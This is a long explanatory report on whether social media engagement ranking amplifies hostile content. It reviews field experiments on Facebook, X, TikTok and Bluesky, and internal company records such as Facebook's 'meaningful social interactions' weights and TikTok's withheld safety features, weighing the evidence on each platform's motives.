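Alongside their survey on toxic posts, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a field experiment to test whether such posts keep people on a platform in everyday use. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter. For two weeks, a browser extension only recorded what participants did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments from about half of them. A post counted as toxic if software predicted that more than three in ten people would find it so rude or disrespectful that they might leave a discussion. About 7% of the content the platforms served met that standard.

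| Effect of hiding toxic posts | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent per day | Down 1.3 minutes (9%) | No clear change | Down 0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Ads seen | Down 27% | Down 6% (weak evidence) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of what users wrote | Down 30% | Down 25% | No clear change |

On Facebook, the people with the cleaner feed saw 2.3 fewer ads a day. At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand ad views, Facebook would lose about 1.5 cents a day per user, or $5.60 a year. For 100 million users, the loss would be about $560 million a year.

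The same people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, which offset most of the roughly 2.3 minutes that the three platforms lost in total. If one platform cleaned up its feed and its rivals did not, much of the time it lost would therefore go to those rivals. That would worry any company that competes for users, whether or not it sells advertising.

Users' own posts became less toxic, which suggests that hostility spreads from user to user. Part of the drop may have occurred because users saw fewer insults that they might have answered angrily.

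The volunteers were heavy computer users, and Democrats were overrepresented. The overall fall in engagement is only weakly significant under a more cautious method of calculating the margin of error, so it is less certain than the table may suggest. These figures come from the January 2025 version of the paper. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report the same main findings in a May 2026 revision.

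### What engagement ranking selects

Experiments that hide toxic posts show how people respond to them, but not whether a platform's ranking makes them more prominent. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of ranking on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated their tweets in random order.

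Studies like this often report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely results vary. If results follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD moves an average case from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and a rise of 0.5 SD to the 69th.

The tweets picked by the engagement ranking expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Users also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

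Users preferred Twitter's ranked tweets to chronological ones by only 0.06 standard deviations overall, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, engagement therefore seems to have been a poor proxy for what users said they wanted.

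Milli and colleagues also reordered each user's 20 or so tweets by which ones the user wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so a feed built on users' wishes may spare them abuse while still showing them abuse of other people. A larger pool of tweets might have included civil posts by opponents that users would have welcomed.

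This study compared feeds at a single moment, so it can't show whether the ranked tweets changed anyone's opinions for long. The ranking probably also influenced the chronological feed, because people follow accounts they first see in the ranked one.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that engagement ranking also tended to amplify toxic posts on Bluesky. The researchers found that a chronological feed and one designed to diversify what users see both contained less contentious material and still gave people a positive experience.

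### Effects on political attitudes

Several experiments have tested whether changing a feed changes how people feel about their political opponents. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of American users during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

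The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers changed the feeds for the last seven. They moved hostile posts down for some people and added more for others, then compared each group with people whose feeds they left alone. In total, 1,256 people finished the study.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100), the day after | Up 2.1 | Down 2.5 |
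| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | Down 5.1 | Up 5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | Down 3.7 | Up 4.4 |

The change in warmth is about as large as the average change in the United States over three years, but the margin of error is wide. For people who saw fewer hostile posts, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about four points. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, so they were probably brief.

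*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and longer test. For up to six months around the same election, 9,386 people saw either their usual feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down. Another added news from a politically mixed list of reliable outlets.

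Averaged across the five alternative feeds, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Support for political violence and empathy for opponents didn't clearly change. Only three of the ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test changed significantly, and one of those got worse. People reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms, mainly when the new feed added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

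These experiments used rankings designed by researchers. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the ranking X was using in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. This let them measure the effect of turning the ranking on for people who had been using the chronological feed, and of turning it off for people who had been using the ranked one.

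| | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Up 0.14 SD | No clear change |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | Up 0.12 SD | No clear change |
| Following conservative activists | Up 0.18 SD | No clear change |
| Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party | No clear change | No clear change |

Among people used to the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch.

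Turning the ranking off didn't have the opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people keep following the accounts they discovered through the ranked feed. Someone who follows a conservative activist after seeing him there, for example, will still see his posts after switching to the chronological feed. But the people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results, though they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

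It is also unclear how much of the political effect comes from ranking by engagement. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were only 3% more common. This may be because conservative posts drew more engagement, or because someone at X wanted them to spread. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend partly on the owner's preferences. They also cite an earlier study that found the ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences can't be the whole explanation.

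### The dispute over the 2020 election studies

The best-known earlier experiments found no detectable effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what some users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Separate experiments replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and removed political ads. The chronological feed did reduce the time people spent on the platforms.

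Gauthier and colleagues argue that the experiment with the chronological feed tested only what happens when people lose the ranking. In their own study, removing the ranking had no effect on attitudes either. A null result of this kind therefore doesn't show that people were unaffected when they first encountered the ranking. Another reading is that ranking may matter little because people's politics are fairly settled by the time they open an app.

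Milli and colleagues add that the 2020 studies, like other experiments on readers, couldn't measure how ranking changes what people post. Critics also worry about studies that depend on a company's cooperation. Companies can change their ranking at any time, even during an experiment, without telling the researchers, which is a problem for independent studies as well.

The experiments disagree less than the headlines suggest. On X, turning engagement ranking on or off did not affect hostility between the parties, matching the 2020 results from Facebook and Instagram. The experiments that did reduce this hostility targeted particular kinds of post, and their effects were small. The 2020 results are good evidence that giving one person a chronological feed for a few months won't make her less partisan, but weak evidence about how a decade of engagement ranking has affected politics.

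### The cost to the platform

Experiments give very different estimates of how much engagement platforms lose by making feeds less hostile. If platforms lost none, engagement incentives would be a poor explanation for the hostility.

In the largest experiment, Kalra (2025) studied eight million users of a popular TikTok-like platform in India, some of whom received random posts instead of personalised ones. Among users with the random feed, exposure to hateful posts about minorities fell by 27% and use of the platform fell by 35%. If the 27% refers to the total number of hateful posts seen, lower use could account for the whole fall. These users also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, which suggests that some people were keen to spread such material even without personalised ranking.

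A random feed removes the cookery videos a person likes along with everything else, so this result says more about the value of personalisation than about the value of hate. More selective changes cost much less:

| Change to the feed | Effect on use |
|---|---|
| Random posts on the Indian platform | Down 35% |
| Toxic posts hidden on Facebook | Time down 9% |
| Hostile political posts moved down on X | No clear change |
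| Five alternative rankings, averaged: Facebook | Down 0.37 minutes a day |
| Five alternative rankings, averaged: Reddit | Down 0.20 minutes a day |
| Five alternative rankings, averaged: X | Up 0.32 minutes a day |

An experiment that finds no clear change in engagement may still have missed a drop that would matter to a company. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. That is 16% lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance because each group had only a few hundred people. A company that tested the same change on ten million users would know whether the drop was real, and might reject the change if it was.

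The increase in time on X is the most surprising result, because if X ranked posts purely to keep people on the site, almost any change by outsiders should reduce the time users spend there. X may have been bad at maximising time, or may have been maximising something else, such as replies. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform faces a trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business. The researchers measured time only on computers, so time on phones might have changed differently. One of the five alternatives, which favoured posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, reduced time on X.

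These losses might not be due to the removal of hostile posts in particular. Platforms tune their feeds for engagement, so hiding any 7% of posts might reduce it, whether or not they were toxic. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that time on Facebook didn't fall when the 2020 researchers showed users fewer posts from like-minded sources. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment that didn't alter a tuned feed, and found that toxic posts made people more likely to open the comments. Toxicity itself therefore probably holds attention, though the 9% fall in time on Facebook may overstate how much.

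### Habit, distress and the average user

Most of these experiments concern hostility. Researchers have mostly studied compulsive use and distress by getting people to use social media less.

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested how far social media use reflects habit and weak self-control. Offering people $2.50 for every hour they cut reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, according to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it was partly habit. People also cut back when given a tool to limit their own screen time, which suggests that they had been using social media more than they wanted to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

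Giving up social media seems to make people slightly happier on average. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main studies. Deactivating Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. Deactivating it before the 2020 election improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 standard deviations. A study of Facebook's spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006 found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

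The college study is useful for judging incentives partly because it compares whole colleges, so it includes the effect of everyone else joining, which a study that pays individuals to quit leaves out. It also covers a period almost entirely before Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, so engagement ranking can't explain most of the harm it found. Unfavourable comparison with other students is a likelier cause, and that can happen on a network without any ranking. But Facebook has changed so much since then that the size of the effect may be a poor guide to the apps teenagers use now.

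The evidence that changing the feed improves mental health is weaker than the evidence for quitting. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings had no effect on wellbeing, and Gauthier and colleagues found the same for X's ranking. The 2026 mental health study followed 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on computers, some of whom had an extension that hid toxic posts. After six weeks, hiding these posts had worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD, or 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and one point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

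Hiding a similar amount of random, non-toxic material had no such effect, so gaps in the feed don't seem to be the cause. The researchers suggest that people lost touch with what their friends were arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from celebrities and organisations, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are organised by topic and users often don't know each other.

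An experiment with 742 users found no clear effect on wellbeing from hiding toxic posts, though only about half of them answered the final survey. This surprising result comes from a fairly small study and needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it complicates economic models of harmful content, since a heated argument among friends may hold people's attention partly because they value being there, though it could still hurt the person it is about.

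Researchers also disagree about whether heavy social media use is an addiction. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), describes both sides. Some researchers point out that compulsive users lose control, feel something like withdrawal and carry on despite the harm. Others reply that the evidence relies on self-reports, that repeated studies haven't confirmed it, and that many heavy users have no serious impairment unless they already had other problems. Nesi thinks "addiction" may fit a small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously disrupts their lives, but not the vast majority. Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who opposes recent court verdicts against Meta and YouTube, cites her view to support his argument that social media is not inherently harmful to children.

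Small average effects are compatible with serious harm to some people. If social media lowered the wellbeing of one person in 20 by one standard deviation (SD) and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.05 SD, the same as if everyone's wellbeing fell by 0.05 SD. These two cases call for different remedies, but researchers can't tell them apart from the average alone. People who feel unable to quit social media are also probably less likely to volunteer for a study that asks them to. Most of these experiments recruited adults, while much of the public argument is about children.

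### From effects to motives

Nearly all these experiments change the feed for only a few people. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce hostility more, because politicians and other prominent users would adapt to the new ranking. This is plausible, given how people respond to likes and how reading toxic content makes their own writing more toxic. But the platform could also lose more activity, because if everyone wrote fewer comments, users would have less to come back and read.

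No experiment covers every step from engagement ranking to lasting harm. Milli and colleagues showed that Twitter's ranking favoured angry tweets, but not that those tweets had lasting effects. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts affect how people feel about opponents, but they chose which posts to move, so their results don't depend on how those posts got into the feed. Gauthier and colleagues tested a whole ranking, but it differed from the chronological feed in many ways. For example, it showed posts from strangers and less than half as many posts from news organisations. Combining these findings is reasonable, but it assumes that they hold across different people, years and platforms.

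The experiment also left Facebook's revenue model unchanged, since the company earned its money from advertising whether or not the extension hid a user's toxic posts. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), an article by one of the researchers, presents the experiment as a response to concerns about the advertising business model. The fall in ads seen shows that Facebook would lose advertising revenue by hiding toxic posts. But a 9% fall in time spent would also be unwelcome to a company that earned nothing from ads and wanted more daily users than its rivals, or to one that sold virtual gifts, if people who stay longer buy more. All three would have a reason to keep the toxic posts, so the experiment can't show which motive led to the ranking Facebook uses.

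Some researchers have changed the advertising instead. The 2020 project removed political ads from some users' feeds, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, treats the number of ads as a price that users pay in attention. These studies can show how people react to ads, but not what feed Facebook would have built without advertising. Evidence of why a company chose its ranking has to come mainly from its own records, including the alternatives its staff tested and the reasons they gave for rejecting them.

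## What did the companies' own research find, and what did they do about it?

Company records can show which changes staff tested and why managers rejected them. Most of the public records come from employees who leaked them or from lawyers suing the companies. Both had reasons to pick the most damaging pages, and the companies say the selection misrepresents them. It therefore matters whether someone wrote down the reason for a decision at the time or a former employee recalled it years later.

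### Thirty points for a comment

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and they had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). The article was part of a series based on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager.

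In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact more with friends and family. He said that passively watching videos was worse for their wellbeing, and that he expected the time they spent on Facebook to fall. The company said much less publicly about the drop in engagement. In a training video, an employee gave staff both reasons for the change, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

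The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points to each kind of response:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment or reshare | 30 |

Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only shared a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five or so different words, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. "You are a complete idiot" would have qualified, and from a stranger it was worth 9 points, compared with 0.3 for a stranger's like.

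Staff had a little over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to predict how many original posts people would then write. The weights therefore reflected both what users said they valued and what would get them to post more.

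By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The evidence on time spent is inconsistent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a November 2019 research note quoted by Metz lists both time spent on News Feeds and revenue among the measures that rose.

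In April 2018, Facebook staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and they thought recommending more video could make up the loss. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and video. Bringing video back where daily use fell suggests that Facebook's main motive was not to protect people from passive viewing.

In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while self-care articles and animal stories did poorly. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. In November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

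Political parties noticed too, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so neither was impartial. But Facebook's own click data supported the publishers' complaint.

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on limiting false and harmful posts, proposed several fixes. One was to reduce the extra credit the ranking gave a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share it or comment on it. Early tests suggested that doing this for posts about civic matters and health helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other posts. In a memo, she told colleagues that he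 was open to testing the idea, but wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This is fairly strong evidence, because a senior employee recorded the reason soon after the meeting. The employee gave the engagement measure itself as the reason and did not mention advertising.

Public image also influenced the weights. Facebook had reduced the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it told staff that the reaction would soon be worth zero points. When choosing between zero and half a point, staff had asked the communications department which would be more "externally defendable".

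A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will exploit any ranking to some extent, and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's proposal, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

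### Compulsive use and Project Mercury

Facebook also studied whether people could control how much they used it. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a filing by American school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, quotes many of the findings. Meta's researchers counted use as "problematic" if people very often felt guilty about it or unable to control it, and also very often found that it harmed their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity.

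In 2018 Meta's researchers surveyed 20,000 American users and classed 3.1% as having severe problems and 55% as having mild ones. Meta later published 3.1% as an upper bound on problematic use, which is accurate only if mild cases are excluded. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries put problematic use at 12.5%. The school districts say Meta never published that result. The two surveys don't show that problematic use grew, because the researchers changed the questions and the countries surveyed.

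Surveys like these can't show whether Facebook caused the problems. In late 2019, Meta designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while others carried on as usual. In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta then stopped the project, saying that news coverage of the company had biased the participants.

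That objection has some force, because people know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it makes people miserable may expect to feel better. But researchers still learned something from published studies of account deactivation, which have the same weakness. A pilot is also a chance to find and fix such faults. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, asked colleagues whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping bad results quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies.

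In December 2020, US senators asked Facebook whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression or anxiety. Facebook said it could not. The school districts call that answer a lie. The pilot wasn't a study of teenage girls, so it doesn't directly contradict the answer, but the senators would surely have wanted to know about it.

The quoted messages about stopping the study concern Meta's reputation, not lost users or advertising. Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* that Meta spokesman Andy Stone says the company ended the study because its method was flawed. The passages quoted in the school districts' brief don't give the size of the effect or the number of participants, so we can't tell from them how much Meta learned from the pilot.

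### Private accounts for teenagers

On a private Instagram account, only approved followers can see what the owner posts, which makes it harder for adult strangers to get to know a teenager. The school districts allege that Meta's researchers recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default in about 2019. The company then asked its growth team to estimate how this would affect use. By 2020 the team expected Instagram to lose about 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year with the change, and Meta did not adopt it that year.

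The prediction is plausible, because a teenager with a private account gets fewer followers, likes and comments from strangers, and so fewer notifications to bring her back. A network funded entirely by subscriptions might lose users in the same way. But a growth team's estimate of how many teenagers would leave doesn't account for the unwanted messages that the others would avoid.

Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default in July 2021 and began extending the setting to most other teenagers in September 2024. Horwitz reports that the school districts also allege that concerns about growth delayed for years work to stop predators from contacting minors, and that Meta pressed safety staff to circulate arguments for not acting. Stone disputes the allegations and calls the company's safety work "broadly effective".

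### Reels and the threat from TikTok

Meta's staff described TikTok's growth among American teenagers as an "existential threat" to the company, according to the school districts' brief. Instagram responded in 2020 with Reels, its own feed of short videos. It released more than 100 changes to Reels in the first half of 2021, and staff found that 17 of them had made Reels less safe. A witness testified that Meta didn't test the changes in combination, and later saw that together they had made safety worse.

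In March 2026 the BBC published further documents and interviews with more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave the BBC an internal paper comparing comments on Reels with those on Instagram's main feed. Bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in the Reels comments, hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence or incitement was 7% more prevalent.

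The 75% figure measures how common bullying was, not how much engagement it produced. If 4 in 1,000 comments on the main feed were bullying, for example, the figure for Reels would be 7 in 1,000. Motyl blames Meta for launching Reels without enough safeguards. But that may not explain the whole difference, because Reels shows people many videos by strangers, and commenters may be ruder to strangers than to friends.

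Brandon Silverman, whose company Facebook bought in 2016, recalled safety teams struggling to get small numbers of new staff while another team said it had just been given 700 people for Reels. The BBC reports that Meta refused requests for two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections, together less than 2% of the 700. The comparison shows which new staff Meta was willing to pay for at the time, but not how many safety staff it already had.

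Motyl also said that safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement before they could introduce a new protection. According to Motyl, those teams had an incentive to refuse because toxic material got more engagement.

A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, makes the most direct claim about money. His team worked to reduce borderline content, which is legal but judged harmful, such as misogynistic posts and conspiracy theories. He says that as Meta fell behind TikTok, a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting such posts if users were engaging with them. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said. He described colleagues looking anywhere for another 2% or 3% of revenue in the next quarter.

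If Tim is right, Meta knowingly let more harmful material into its feeds to please investors. But he is anonymous and was recalling what managers had told him, so his account is weaker evidence than Stepanov's memo. Meta denies that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain. Some of the BBC's documentary evidence was not new. The internal study that compares the feed to fast food is the November 2018 memo on negative comments, which Metz had already quoted in an article.

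### The users TikTok left unprotected

TikTok's own research had supported many concerns about child safety, as Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported in *States probed TikTok for years*. In December 2021 the company announced that it was testing ways to break up long runs of videos on subjects such as loneliness and extreme dieting. By early 2022 it had given the safeguard to 90% of its American users and withheld it from the other 10%, about 15 million people, who served as a control group.

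Bloomberg revealed this in August 2026, based on a confidential TikTok review that was under court seal. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the review's explanation that the decision was "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics. The test ran for up to a year, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026).

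TikTok staff wrote the review in March 2023, after Bloomberg asked about a 16-year-old boy in New York who had died by suicide the year before. TikTok had placed him in the control group about a month before his death. Staff analysed 7,563 videos TikTok served him in his last two weeks. About 73% followed TikTok's rules but dealt with subjects such as mental health struggles or sadness over a breakup, and almost 10% broke the rules. The review can't show whether the safeguard would have saved him. The videos that broke the rules point to a separate failure, since TikTok's policy was to remove them for everyone.

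Testing a safety feature on only some users can be reasonable, because the feature may not work or may even do harm. In one experiment on mental health, hiding toxic posts seems to have done harm. Some critics of engagement ranking also want platforms to run year-long tests with control groups.

The size of the group is harder to justify on safety grounds. Suppose 60% of TikTok's 150 million American users open the app on a given day. With a control group of 15 million, the company could measure a change in that share to within about 0.026 percentage points, or 39,000 users. With a group of 150,000, it could measure the change to within 0.25 points, or about 370,000 users. The smaller group would be more than enough to show whether people were seeing fewer runs of sad videos. The larger one would help detect very rare harms, but it would also help detect a tiny loss of daily users, which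 is the purpose mentioned in the review.

The review recommended a control group of less than 1% and keeping the same users in it for seven days, instead of six months or a year. According to an update, even a group one-tenth the size had left out at least 1.8 million Americans. These details appear in Bloomberg's original article, which nooneplannedthis reproduces in *The Headline Shook Me*. A former TikTok safety worker told Bloomberg that such tests are common but that this one should have excluded minors and videos about suicide. TikTok says the test was a routine check of whether its safety changes worked as intended, and that it has since refined its methods. US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) have asked the company for the results and the number of minors involved.

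A second set of tests seems worse, because it involved people who had asked for help. TikTok's "Algo Refresh" tool is meant to reset a user's recommendations. New York alleges that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of people, including children, a version that did nothing, and let them believe it had worked. The state says the company compared them with other users to measure the tool's effect on time on the app and advertising revenue (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). A TikTok product manager had objected that the feature was about "transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

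TikTok has acknowledged in court that some users in its tests keep the original version of the app, but it denies that this makes the app less safe for them (Claims Journal, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*, 2026).

The BBC's source at TikTok, a member of the safety staff it calls Nick, described a different motive. He showed reporters an internal dashboard where a complaint from a politician who had been compared to a chicken had higher priority than one from a 16-year-old in Iraq, who said someone was sharing sexualised images purporting to be of her. Nick believes the company wanted to stay on good terms with governments, which could regulate or ban it.

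The dashboard supports what Nick says about priorities, but the motive he describes is his interpretation. TikTok says dedicated teams handle child safety cases separately, so a low rank in Nick's queue may not have meant a slow response. The company called the whistleblowers' claims "fabricated".

### Sorting the decisions by motive

| Decision | Apparent motive | Evidence for the motive |
|---|---|---|
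| Facebook gives comments and reshares more weight | User growth, alongside the stated concern for wellbeing | Internal memos and training videos |
| Zuckerberg holds back a wider change to reshares | Engagement | Stepanov's memo |
| Meta stops Project Mercury | Reputation and political risk, unless the method was the real reason | Staff messages quoted by plaintiffs |
| Meta delays private accounts for teenagers | User growth | The plaintiffs' account of internal estimates |
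| Meta rushes out Reels | Competition for teenagers | Documents and testimony quoted by plaintiffs |
| Meta stops limiting borderline content | Competition, share price and revenue | An anonymous former engineer |
| TikTok withholds its safeguard | Measuring daily use | TikTok's own review |
| TikTok tests a tool that does nothing | Measuring time and advertising revenue | New York's lawsuit |
| TikTok puts politicians' complaints first | Political risk | An anonymous employee's interpretation |

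Revenue is an explicit reason in only two of these nine cases, and both rest on disputed accounts. The better-documented reasons mostly concern users and engagement. We would expect this if growth were a motive in its own right, but also if everyone at Meta took it for granted that users bring in advertising money and so saw no need to mention it.

Documents and testimony link use of Meta's platforms to its revenue. A 2018 document quoted by the school districts put the company's losses from teenagers' declining use at about $12 billion in present value, the value today of money it would have earned over many years. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites testimony from Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, in concluding that the company must maintain or increase users and engagement to keep its revenue.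 Because of this link, the records can't show that Meta would have made the same choices without advertising, but they do show that its managers could reject a safety measure to protect user numbers without first estimating the lost ad revenue.

The plaintiffs' lawyers also had more than 6 million internal documents from the four companies to choose from, and the school districts' brief often quotes only a few words from each one it cites. Lawyers have little reason to quote a meeting at which managers accepted slower growth to make a product safer, so nobody can use these filings to estimate how often managers chose growth over safety. Stone accuses the plaintiffs of relying on "cherrypicked quotes and misinformed opinions". In a related case brought by 29 states, the court found enough disputed facts for a trial on the claims that Meta deceived the public and treated young users unfairly,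 but it did not decide who was right. Still, selective quotation is a stronger objection to a researcher's joke about Instagram being a drug than to Stepanov's memo, which records a specific decision and the reason for it.

Some internal findings also suggest that harmful design can hurt growth. According to a 2023 Instagram presentation cited by the court, teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. These teenagers may have differed from the rest in other ways. But if compulsive use does drive people away, a company that wants to keep its users for years has a business reason to reduce it, even if people then spend less time on the app in the short term.

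## Why do platforms keep ranking by engagement when other measures exist?

Greed can't fully explain why a company would keep encouraging compulsive use that drives people away, since losing users hurts the company too. Even a platform that only wanted to please its users could misjudge what they want, because it learns this mainly by recording what they do.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that ranks by engagement to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips and the host kindly refills it, though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad, but the host sees only an empty bowl in either case.

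### Two selves and one set of clicks

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and wants to see a certain number of posts. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. If that post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one even if the reflective self has had enough.

Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

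- **v** is the average value of a post to the reflective self while she still wants more.
- **W** is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time a post takes.
- **q** is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self wants another.
- **p** is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The user first sees an average of 1/(1 − q) posts that she wants. She then sees another p/(1 − p) that she doesn't want, and each of these wastes time worth W. So, on average:

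posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take an invented user for whom v is 2 and W is 1, and give her two different feeds:

| | Feed with more that she wants | Feed that is harder to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wanting another post (q) | 87.5% | 80% |
| Chance that a post hooks her (p) | 50% | 80% |
| Posts she wants | 8 | 5 |
| Posts she sees after she has had enough | 1 | 4 |
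| Total posts seen | 9 | 9 |
| Net value | 7 | 1 |

A platform that counts posts per visit can't tell these feeds apart. Suppose it started with a feed that showed her five posts she wanted and one she didn't, for a net value of 4. Switching to either new feed would raise her use by 50%, but one would make her much better off and the other much worse off.

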